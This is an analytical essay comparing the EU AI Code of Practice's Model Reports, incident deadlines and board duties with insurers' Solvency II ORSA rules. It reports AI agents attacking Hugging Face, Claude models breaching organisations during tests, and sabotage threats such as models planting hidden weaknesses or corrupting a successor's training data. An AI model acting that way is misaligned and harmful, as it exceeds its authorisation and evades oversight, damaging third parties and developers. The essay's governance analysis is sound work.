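Appendix 2 doesn't settle whether a model that qualified in this way can become the reference for the next one. If it can, and five successive releases each gained 2 points on a test of laboratory skills, the last would score 10 points above the model that outside evaluators had tested. The developer would have to notice that these minor gains no longer added up to a minor change.

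### Rules that cover the whole developer

Parts of the Code apply to the whole company. The Framework must take into account all the models the developer is building, selling or using. The developer must also assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and state in a Security Goal which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include at least insiders, and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

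The nearest equivalent to the ORSA's firm-wide view is the Framework assessment, which the developer carries out at least every 12 months once it has a model on the market. The developer checks whether its rules are adequate for its models, now and over the coming year, and whether it has followed them. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them. A developer could complete this assessment properly and still not know how much risk its models pose together, because the assessment covers the rules and compliance with them.

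The developer must give the AI Office its Framework and any updates, but the Code doesn't require it to send the assessment. Unless the Office asks for more information, it may learn about a breach only if the developer changes the Framework as a result.

### Risks that several models share

Reading several Model Reports together can give a misleading picture of a developer's overall security risk. Suppose a developer has four models, and thieves have a 2% chance of stealing each one in a given year. If the models are on entirely separate systems, the chance of losing all four is 0.02⁴, or about 1 in 6 million. If they share the same storage and passwords, one break-in could expose them all, and the chance is close to 2%. Each Model Report could contain the same 2% figure in both cases. The Code requires every report to describe security measures, so a careful reader might notice the shared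 storage, but nobody has to calculate how it affects the combined risk.

A mistake in a company's processes can also affect more than one model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Filters may work perfectly in tests of each model, and the report on that model may describe them accurately, even though the company fails to apply them to one of the ways people access its models. The Framework assessment is better placed to catch this because it covers whether the company follows its own rules.

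The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes collusion with other AI systems, conflict between them, and poor coordination, so a developer can't treat its model as if it always worked alone. But the danger from a large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) also depends on how many the company runs and what they have permission to do, as in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the agents run on several models, no single Model Report has to bring those facts together.

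### Models used inside the company

Developers often use a model for their own research and programming before they sell it, and some models never leave the company. The Code contains several duties that apply before release:

- The developer must assess risks throughout development, with lighter tests at points that it sets in its Framework.
- It must proceed with development or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.
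- It must protect the unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft by outsiders, by employees or by the model itself.
- It must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release.
- It must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, and normally give the AI Office the Model Report by that time.

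The Code defines "use" to include the developer's own use, so the developer must find the risks acceptable for internal use too. But the first full assessment isn't due until release, and the lighter tests before then don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. A developer could use a model in its own research for six months before completing the tests the Code requires for release to customers. The AI Office would have no Model Report during that time, and would never receive one if the developer never released the model.

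The Office might still learn about unreleased models indirectly, from reports on released ones. Each report must outline any use of the model in building or testing other models, and how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. An unreleased research model could appear in that outline, but without its own test results.

The AI Act leaves some doubt about how much further the Office could go. Under recital 97, a developer that builds its model into its own product has generally placed the model on the market, but there is an exemption for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Research on the company's next model could arguably fall inside or outside this exemption.

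California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers part of this gap. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The duty doesn't depend on a release, so its timing suits internal models better than the Code's does. But a summary contains much less than a Model Report, and the developer chooses how to assess the risk.

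Anthropic handles SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's charge that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, a company can report regularly on internal use without committing to any particular limit on it.

### What a firm-wide report could hide

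One remedy would be to assess the whole developer, as supervisors expect of insurers, but this could make one dangerous model harder to notice. Suppose a developer has five models and uses a test of biological skills on which a score of 50 or more requires stricter safeguards. Four models score 10 and one scores 80. The average is 24, well below the threshold, even though a malicious user would need only the model that scored 80. Weighting the scores by how often customers use each model would lower the average further if the dangerous one were rarely used.

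An insurer can offset a loss in one business against a profit in another, but harmless models don't make up for one that helps someone build a weapon. A company-wide report would therefore need to keep the Code's rule that each risk of each model has to pass separately.

A firm-wide report has to consider each model's capability and safeguards together. For a given risk, a less capable model with weaker safeguards may be more dangerous in practice than the most capable one, so assessing only the most capable model could miss the greater danger.

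### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has published both kinds of assessment. In February 2026 it released a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, which covered only threats caused largely by the model's own actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, covered the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and was the first report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

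Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires each Risk Report to cover every model the company has released by a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must also cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings (the model working against its developers' intentions where it could do serious damage) or from automated research. Any internal model that carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

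Anthropic decides whether the other internal models meet this standard. An unusual ability in biology wouldn't by itself bring an internal model within the rules, because the criteria cover only misalignment and automated research. The policy requires Anthropic to review decisions to use a covered model internally between reports and to say whether they still appear reasonable.

The February report has a section for each of four threats. Anthropic chose one or two models to examine closely for each threat and discussed others more briefly where they mattered.

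| Threat | Models examined most closely | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model with access to important systems | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
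| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Claude Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The table includes Claude Sonnet 4 because it was the most capable model under Anthropic's less extensive safeguards. Opus 4.6 had more knowledge of biology and chemistry but also had stronger safeguards. Anthropic examined both, so it did not assume that the most capable model was also the most dangerous.

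The section on sabotage also covers harm that passes from one model to another. For instance, a model that helps with programming might insert hidden weaknesses that a later model could exploit, or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Anthropic considered such routes separately before rating the threat as a whole. It concluded that the risk from each of the four threats was low and that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, but it did not try to add the four ratings together.

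Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on reviewing models before internal deployment and on monitoring their use afterwards. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also described an internal model, known only as Model 2, that it did not intend to release. The Code would not have required a Model Report for such a model.

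The August report impressed at least one early sceptic, thezvi (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. The US congressman Casar (2026), however, complained in September that the company had not addressed his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised environment. Adding such a count to a rating such as "low" would be useful because readers could compare the counts from one report to the next.

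Anthropic's approach covers more models than the Code but fewer risks. The Code requires assessment of cyber offence and harmful manipulation, but neither is among the four threats in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic acknowledges that its Risk Reports may not meet every legal requirement and says it will use separate documents to meet the rest. It can also change the scope because the policy is voluntary, and it has already revised the policy four times since February.

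*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. A future version of the Code could borrow from the Risk Reports in the same way, keeping the separate Model Reports but also asking each developer for a regular account of all its models, including internal ones. Insurance groups already report at two levels, and their single ORSA document suggests a sensible condition for combining the two kinds of report, which is that a supervisor must still be able to find the result for each part.

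## When is each report due, and what forces a new one?

Insurers report at regular intervals, while AI developers' reports are tied to product launches. Both must also reassess their risks when something important changes between scheduled reports. Such changes are common in AI, so the triggers for an early reassessment matter at least as much as the regular due dates.

### The insurer's yearly cycle

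The current Article 45, as EIOPA reproduces it, requires an ORSA "regularly and without any delay following any significant change" in the insurer's risk profile, but doesn't specify how often "regularly" is. EIOPA's guidelines, in a copy from FMA, Austria's financial supervisor, let the insurer set the frequency, but it has to justify its choice in its ORSA policy. From 30 January 2027, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) replaces "regularly" with "annually". An insurer that wants a longer interval will then have to qualify for one of the exceptions.

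Neither version of the article defines a significant change. Suppose the invented trade credit insurer passes half of its trade credit losses to a reinsurer, and in September the reinsurer ends the contract. The insurer's share of any future trade credit loss doubles, so it has to carry out an off-cycle ORSA instead of waiting for next spring's assessment. A bad month for claims probably wouldn't require one if the insurer had allowed for such months in its last assessment.

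The filing deadline is less clear than it used to be. The original Article 312 of the Delegated Regulation requires an insurer to send its ORSA supervisory report to the supervisor within two weeks of concluding the assessment. The Commission has since replaced that article in an amending regulation, which it published in February 2026 as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). In the version the Commission adopted in October 2025, the new Article 312 covers a different subject and sets no ORSA deadline.

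The amended Directive may supply the missing deadline. It gives insurers 16 weeks from the end of their financial year to submit yearly information under Article 35, and Article 45 makes ORSA results part of the information reported under Article 35. On that reading, an insurer whose year ends on 31 December 2027 would have until 21 April 2028. That would suit a routine ORSA but would be too slow for an urgent one. If the trade credit insurer finished its off-cycle ORSA in late September 2027, the supervisor might not see it for almost seven months. A supervisor could ask for the results sooner, and guidelines or national rules could restore the two-week deadline, but neither step was needed under the original Article 312.

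Under EIOPA (2026), public solvency reports follow the old rules for the 2026 financial year and the new ones for 2027. An off-cycle ORSA isn't tied to a financial year in the same way, so an insurer that completes one in early 2027 would be wise to report it within two weeks.

### Which insurers may wait two years

From 30 January 2027, an insurer that qualifies as "small and non-complex" may carry out its ORSA every two years. A typical non-life insurer has to meet seven criteria for two financial years in a row:

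- It writes no more than €100 million of non-life premiums a year.
- Its claims and expenses have averaged less than its premiums over the past three years.
- Aircraft, shipping, cargo, credit and surety insurance make up no more than 30% of its non-life premiums.
- Its premiums from other member states are below €20 million or 10% of the total.
- Its capital charges for market risk and certain other investment risks are no more than 20% of its investments.
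- The reinsurance it sells to other insurers brings in no more than half of its premiums.
- It complies with the SCR.

For life insurers, the main size limit is €1 billion of technical provisions. Insurers that use an internal model never qualify. The trade credit insurer wouldn't qualify either if trade credit made up more than 30% of its premiums.

The insurer notifies its supervisor, with evidence and a declaration that it plans no strategic change in the next three years that would make it fail the criteria. If the supervisor doesn't object within two months, the insurer gets the status. Supervisors have four months for notifications made in the first six months, so an insurer that notifies its supervisor on 30 January 2027 may have to wait until 30 May. An insurer loses the status if it fails any of the criteria for two years running.

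Many captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover its own group's risks, can also use the two-year cycle. To qualify, a captive must cover almost nobody outside the group and must not sell compulsory liability insurance.

Larger insurers can apply too. Under Article 327e of the amended Delegated Regulation, the usual limits are €2 billion of non-life premiums and €12 billion of life technical provisions, which are 20 and 12 times the limits for small insurers. The insurer must also hold no more than 5% of its home market. A supervisor may waive these size limits if the insurer's risk profile is low enough.

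Under the remaining conditions, the insurer's own funds must exceed the SCR by an appropriate margin, and the supervisor must be satisfied with its last ORSA. The insurer also needs an effective process for noticing when an off-cycle ORSA is necessary, and enough staff and other resources to produce one. Insurers on the two-year cycle must still reassess without delay after a significant change, so the longer interval is safe only if they notice such changes.

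The Code lets a small developer put less detail into its Model Report, but the measures on Model Reports don't give it a slower timetable. This makes sense, because a small company can release a dangerous model, whereas an insurer with few policies can't owe policyholders very much.

### The developer's cycle

The Model Report is normally due by the day the developer places the model on the market. The developer may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains only the developer's reasons for proceeding and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

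The developer can leave the test results, the description of the safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators for the full version. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while customers are already using the model. The delay applies only to the report, not the full risk assessment, so a developer may not use it to release a model before finishing its main safety tests.

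After release, the developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer said would defeat its justification has come about.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies, or the tools available to it, have changed materially or will do so.
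- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods, or doubts about the old tests, suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

The last example has no clear equivalent in Article 45, which refers to changes in the insurer's risk profile. If new research showed that trade credit losses had always been more closely tied to share prices than insurers believed, the trade credit insurer would know more about its risks, but the risks would be the same as before. A careful insurer would start a new ORSA anyway, but a reluctant one could argue that its risk profile hadn't changed. A developer in the same position couldn't make that argument, because the Code's trigger depends on whether the developer's reasoning still holds.

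The regimes also differ on changes the firm makes deliberately. If a developer changes a model in a way that undermines its justification, the developer must reassess the risks and update the report before customers get the new version. The Directive requires an ORSA "following" a significant change, although it also expects insurers to consider the ORSA in their strategic decisions.

For its most capable models, a developer must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

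Every update must reach the AI Office within five business days of being "confirmed", meaning that it has received the approvals the company requires. The same limit applies to a new or revised Framework. As with the original two-week deadline for the ORSA, the period begins only when the firm has finished its work. The work before that point should take no more than a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't quantify.

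### A developer and an insurer in 2027

The table applies these rules to a developer that releases its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. It also shows the trade credit insurer, which finishes its yearly ORSA on 28 May and meets the two-week filing deadline.

| Date | AI developer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Last day to confirm the Framework | |
| 22 February 2027 | AI Office receives the Framework, if the developer confirmed it on the last day | |
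| 1 March 2027 | Release, with a full or interim Model Report | |
| 22 March 2027 | Full Model Report due, if the developer sent an interim one | |
| 28 May 2027 | | Finishes the ORSA |
| 11 June 2027 | | Supervisor receives the ORSA supervisory report |
| 1 September 2027 | Six-month update due, counted from a report delivered on 1 March | |
| 1 March 2028 | Framework assessment due | |
| 28 May 2028 | | Next yearly ORSA due |

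Some of the developer's dates could change. If it notified the Commission about the model on 4 January, the four-week limit after notification would make the Framework due on 1 February instead of 15 February. The Code doesn't say when the six months begin, so a developer that delivered its full report on 22 March could argue that the update isn't due until 22 September.

The Framework assessment must come earlier if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its rules have become inadequate or that it isn't following them.

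### Anthropic's releases in 2026

This calendar applies to a model that goes six months without a successor, but Anthropic has recently released successors sooner than that. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is dated 9 June. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, published results for the next major model in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) on 24 July. The news site 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

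The table treats these as release dates. It assumes that each model is separate under the Code, that it was available in the EU from that day, and that Anthropic delivered a full Model Report at once. Anthropic's actual filings may differ.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous model | Six-month update due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | | 9 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 | 24 January 2027 |
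| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | 1 March 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | 22 March 2027 |

None of these updates is due yet, and some may never be. The six-month rule covers only models that are "amongst" the developer's most capable, and the Code doesn't specify how many that includes. By 9 December, Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 was no longer in the group because Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had overtaken it. It could already have made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, because its six-month date fell in August, after Fable 5 and Opus 5 were released.

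While releases are this frequent, the AI Office doesn't need the six-month rule to learn about the most capable models, because it should receive a new Model Report with each one. It is more likely to struggle to find time to read the reports. For example, if Anthropic had used the full 15 business days for Fable 5.1, the complete report would have been due on 22 September, the day the newer Opus 5.5 came out.

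Older models no longer need six-monthly updates once they drop out of the most capable group, but the other triggers still apply for as long as customers can use them. A new method of getting past safeguards could undermine the justifications for all four models in the table at once, and Anthropic would then have to update all four reports.

The six-month rule matters more when a developer stops releasing new models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had dropped its plan to release a successor in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). If OpenAI releases no other successor, Astra will still be its leading model on 3 March 2027, when the six-month update would be due.

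Even then, OpenAI wouldn't have to send an update if Astra's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools were the same as before. If they had changed enough to undermine the justification, the company should already have updated the report. The six-month rule therefore mainly covers a series of small changes that each seemed too minor to require an update. For example, a model might gain a web browser in October, a longer memory in December and access to payment systems in February, and be much riskier by March than you would expect from any single change.

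OpenAI's decision illustrates a weakness in the exception for an imminent successor. Suppose a developer owes an update on 30 September but plans to skip it because it expects to release a more capable model on 20 October. On 28 September it cancels the release for safety reasons. The exception no longer applies, and the developer has two days to produce a report it hasn't started. The Code has no specific rule for this situation. The AI Office would probably allow extra time, but the Office would then lack an update just when the developer had found something worrying in a related model.

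### Would a yearly report be too slow?

Insurers must carry out an ORSA at least once a year. If the insurance rule applied to developers, a release that significantly changed a developer's risks would also require a new assessment "without any delay". If Anthropic had reported only every January, it would have told the AI Office nothing about its four summer models until they had been on sale for months.

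The more important difference is that the insurer may assess such a change after it has happened. Insurers can usually wait because their capital absorbs losses in the meantime, and supervisors also receive other information during the year. Under the amended Directive, insurers must report quarterly figures within five weeks of the end of each quarter, although supervisors can exempt some insurers. A sharp fall in the trade credit insurer's own funds in August would therefore appear in figures due by 4 November, even if the insurer had wrongly decided against an off-cycle ORSA.

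The Code is right to require an assessment of a new model before its release, because capital can't undo a biological attack and the AI Office doesn't receive quarterly figures that would show a model getting better at biology.

A yearly cycle suits things that change slowly better, such as whether a company follows its own rules, and the Code already uses one for the Framework assessment. It could also work for a report on the whole developer, if the developer had to update it whenever a new model or new internal use significantly changed the company's overall risk.

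### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code has a separate, much faster timetable for serious incidents. The developer must send an initial report within a number of days that depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
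| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A cyberattack that kills nobody has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because an attack may still be spreading and an early warning can help the authorities limit the damage. It can also take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death. In all of these cases, the developer needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm.

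The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. An analysis of the underlying cause can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The developer must meet the first deadline even if it doesn't know something yet, because it can say so in the report.

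### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how these rules might work together. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

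The agents had been taking part in a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

If the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI's finding of 20 July would have made the initial report due by 25 July, 14 days after the attack began. If OpenAI had reported on the last day, the first intermediate report would have been due by 22 August, four days before the public accounts appeared. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so these dates show only what the Code would have required, not what OpenAI sent.

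Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role. A developer could exploit such a gap by investigating slowly. The Code therefore requires developers to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, social media and incident databases, and to help users and other outsiders report them. After 16 July, a developer that had run cyber tests on the dates of the attack would have had good reason to check its records. The AI Office could reasonably ask when the developer first had grounds for suspicion, as well as when it became sure.

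The attack could also have forced new Model Reports. Under the Code, serious incidents are possible grounds for an update, including those involving a "similar model". If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI may have had no Model Report to update for it, but would still have had to reconsider its reports on similar models already on sale. Competitors would have had to do the same if their models had much the same abilities and tendencies. A competitor could argue that its justification was still sound because its own tests were better isolated.

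An update to a Model Report has no fixed deadline like the five days for the incident report. OpenAI took 37 days, from 20 July to 26 August, to publish its technical analysis, and it could have argued that a proper update needed about as long. It seems to have seen a need to change its rules before it published the analysis, because Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that the company planned to revise them. The incident would probably have been sufficient grounds for an early Framework assessment under the Code.

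Late discovery can delay a report by more than any of these deadlines allow. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If a developer doesn't recognise an April breach until late July, its five days to report start then, so it can meet the deadline even though the AI Office has gone uninformed for three months.

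A larger insurer can do its ORSA every two years only if its supervisor is satisfied that it would notice the need for an off-cycle assessment. The Code requires every developer to monitor its models after release, but a developer can skip a six-month update without showing that its monitoring works. As a partial remedy, the AI Office could ask for evidence that the monitoring works before a developer skips an update, including how long the developer took to discover its most recent incidents.

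## What must the board do?

The board must approve an insurer's ORSA, but an AI developer's own procedures determine who approves a Model Report, and that may or may not be the board. This matters because several deadlines in both regimes start only once the firm has approved its own work.

### The insurer's board

Solvency II calls an insurer's board the administrative, management or supervisory body (AMSB), a term that has to cover several national systems. In some countries an insurer has a single board, while in others, such as Germany, one board runs the company and another supervises it. National law can specify which of the two the term means.

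Article 40 of the Directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Responsibility of the administrative, management or supervisory body*, gives the AMSB "ultimate responsibility" for the insurer's compliance with the rules. The board can delegate the ORSA's calculations to its risk team, but it remains responsible if they are wrong.

Under the ORSA guidelines, the board should approve the ORSA policy before any assessment starts, steer how staff carry out the assessment, and challenge the results, including the choice of risks and the assumptions behind the SCR. EIOPA wants the board to know about every material risk, even one that nobody can measure or that the SCR leaves out.

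Directors can challenge a result without redoing the mathematics. Suppose the risk team of the invented trade credit insurer reports a combined charge of €103 million, based on a correlation of 0.75 between its two main risks. One director asks what happens if the correlation is 0.9, and the total rises only to about €107 million. Another asks what happens if the underwriting charge is €60 million instead of €50 million, and the total rises to about €112 million. The board now knows that it should spend more time on the claims estimate than on the correlation.

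The board also tells managers in advance what to do if a risk materialises, for example to stop covering construction firms once bankruptcies pass a certain level. It approves the insurer's short-term and long-term capital plans, which must include alternatives in case conditions are worse than expected. The insurer should tell its staff about the assessment's process and results only after the board has approved both.

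The file for each ORSA includes a record of how the board challenged the assessment. If the record contains no difficult questions, a supervisor has reason to doubt that the board took part. However, even a lively debate in the record may have had no effect.

Much of this detail comes from EIOPA's guidelines. Article 45 requires the insurer as a whole to carry out an ORSA, while the guidelines say the board should approve the results. EIOPA included the ORSA and governance guidelines in its 2026 plan to shorten its rulebook. If it deleted the passages on the board, Article 40 would still make the directors responsible, but it wouldn't specify what they must personally approve.

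### Fit and proper directors

Article 42, *Fit and proper requirements for persons who effectively run the undertaking* (in the copy on the UK's legislation website), requires everyone who effectively runs an insurer or holds another key function to be "fit" and "proper". "Fit" means that their qualifications, knowledge and experience are adequate for sound and prudent management, and "proper" means that they are of good repute and integrity. The insurer must tell its supervisor when the people in these roles change.

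The Delegated Regulation requires the directors to have the necessary skills and experience collectively, so a board can include a lawyer who has never priced a policy as long as other members understand pricing.

The amended Directive is stricter about past offences. The Actuarial Association of Europe pointed out to EIOPA that the new Article 40 sets a ten-year period for relevant offences, while EIOPA's governance guidelines still leave the period to national law. Until EIOPA resolves the inconsistency, an insurer would be wise to use the Directive's ten-year period.

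The consequences an individual director may face depend largely on the country. The German supervisor, BaFin, can demand that an insurer dismiss a director who no longer meets the requirements. The Central Bank of Ireland can fine individuals up to €1 million and disqualify them from senior jobs in finance. Since 2024, senior executives at many Irish insurers have had a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run.

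The Code does not require a developer's directors to pass a fit-and-proper test. It gives indicative qualifications for the people who test models, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, but none for the people who decide whether the results are good enough. Under the AI Act, fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models fall on the provider, not its directors.

Directors of American developers face some risk under company law instead. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith fail to monitor the company's most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of an ice cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. A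 developer's board that never discussed the dangers of its models could face a similar claim. But such suits are hard to win, and they benefit the company and its shareholders, not people harmed by a model.

### Commitment 8 of the Code

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who manages systemic risk. The Code uses the term "management body" for a developer's board, and distinguishes the board's executive function, which sets strategy and runs the company, from its supervisory function, which oversees the executives. One board may perform both functions.

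Measure 8.1 requires the developer to define clearly who oversees its management of systemic risk, who owns the risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is adequate. The developer must spread these responsibilities across the levels of its organisation to suit its structure.

The Code then details one arrangement. A developer that follows all of it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have complied with Measure 8.1. The table shows this arrangement and the lighter version for small and medium-sized companies.

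| Responsibility | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board in its supervisory function, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One supervisory board member may have the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product | No separate rule |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive |
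| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate | The board in its supervisory function periodically assesses the work, for example by approving the Framework assessment |

Separating the ownership of risks from their monitoring is the most valuable part of this arrangement. The head of product should own a model's risks because they have the most control over its release, but they also have the most to gain from an early launch. A chief risk officer with no product to sell is better placed to report that a test went badly. The version for smaller developers doesn't expressly require this separation, which is questionable because one executive could then run research and also monitor its dangers.

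None of these job titles is compulsory. A developer could give oversight to the full board instead of a committee, or have no chief risk officer, and still comply if its responsibilities were clear and suited its structure. It would lose only the presumption, and would have to defend its arrangement if the AI Office questioned it. Insurers also have some choice, since EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance* aim not to unduly restrict how they organise themselves. But an insurer can't move ultimate responsibility away from its AMSB.

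The Code is also vague about what counts as a "suitable independent body". Its glossary defines "independent external", a term for outside evaluators that requires freedom from the developer's control, but doesn't define independence for an oversight body. A council of the developer's own senior staff might call itself independent of the product teams. The AI Office could reasonably reply that people who report to the chief executive aren't independent of the decision they oversee.

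Measure 8.2 gives the board a firmer task. The developer must ensure that its management body checks whether the people responsible for managing systemic risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A board could comply by questioning the safety team's budget, without reading a Model Report.

### What "confirmed" means

The Code comes closest to requiring approval of a Model Report in its definition of "confirmed". A Framework or Model Report, or an update to either, is confirmed when it "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". In practice, developers largely set those procedures themselves, so confirmation may require the board's approval or only a vice-president's signature.

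The developer must explain in its Framework how it will determine that an updated Framework is confirmed. The Code has no matching requirement for Model Reports, and it does not expressly require anyone to have confirmed a first Model Report by the day of the model's release.

Other provisions come near the subject without requiring the board to act:

- Measure 4.2 doesn't say who within the company must decide whether the risks are acceptable.
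- Under Measure 7.2, a truthful account of the decision to proceed could be that the head of research made it alone.
- Commitment 8 has the board or another body oversee the company's processes and measures, which is different from approving a particular result.
- The table's example of a board approving the Framework assessment applies to smaller developers, and even they may choose another method.

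The safety chapter, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, does not require the board to approve either a Model Report or the Framework. An insurer's board, however, is expected to approve the ORSA policy, which is the equivalent of the Framework.

The definition also affects when the five business days for sending an update begin. Suppose a safety team finishes an update on Wednesday 3 March 2027. If a vice-president signs it that day, the AI Office should have it by 10 March. If the procedures require sign-off from a board committee that next meets on 27 April, the deadline moves to 4 May. The Code's instruction to finish updates in a "reasonable amount of time" limits such delays, but a developer could present the longer wait as evidence of careful governance.

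### Should the board approve Model Reports?

The main argument for requiring board approval is that the executives have a conflict of interest. Under the Code's preferred arrangement, the executives responsible for the risk also run research or products. A chief risk officer may object to a release, but the Code doesn't give the officer a veto. If the board had to approve the report, the executives would need to persuade people who hadn't built the model.

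Approval would also make it harder for directors to say later that they hadn't known about a danger. A record of their questions, like the one in an ORSA file, would show what information they had and which doubts they set aside. The Code already expects developers to keep track of key decisions, so this would add little paperwork.

A serious objection to requiring board approval is that it could be too slow. An insurer's board usually approves one ORSA a year, whereas a board that met every three months might have met only once while Anthropic released its four models of summer 2026. A committee that can meet at short notice would reduce the delay, but if it had to approve every minor update, it would probably stop reading them closely.

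Boards may also lack the technical knowledge to judge a test of laboratory skills or cyberattacks. Insurers' boards have the same problem with capital models, so insurance rules require competent boards and clear explanations. A director doesn't need to be a biologist to ask about the safety margin. In the earlier example of a model that scored 42% against a tier of 50%, the key question is why the team allowed only 5 percentage points for uncertainty.

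A less familiar objection is that a developer's board has weaker reasons to be careful than an insurer's. An insurer's shareholders bear the first losses from a mistake, so even a board that cares only about shareholders has some reason to look for mistakes. A developer's shareholders may profit from an early release while other people suffer most of the harm. Board approval is therefore a weaker safeguard in AI unless some board members have a duty to the public or no financial stake in the release.

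EU law already requires boards to approve technical risk measures in other fields. Under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the management bodies of many important companies must approve the measures against cyber risk and take training to understand them. The Digital Services Act requires the boards of very large online platforms to approve the platforms' strategies for managing risks to society and review them at least once a year. Both laws concern standing measures and strategies, so neither requires a board to approve each new product.

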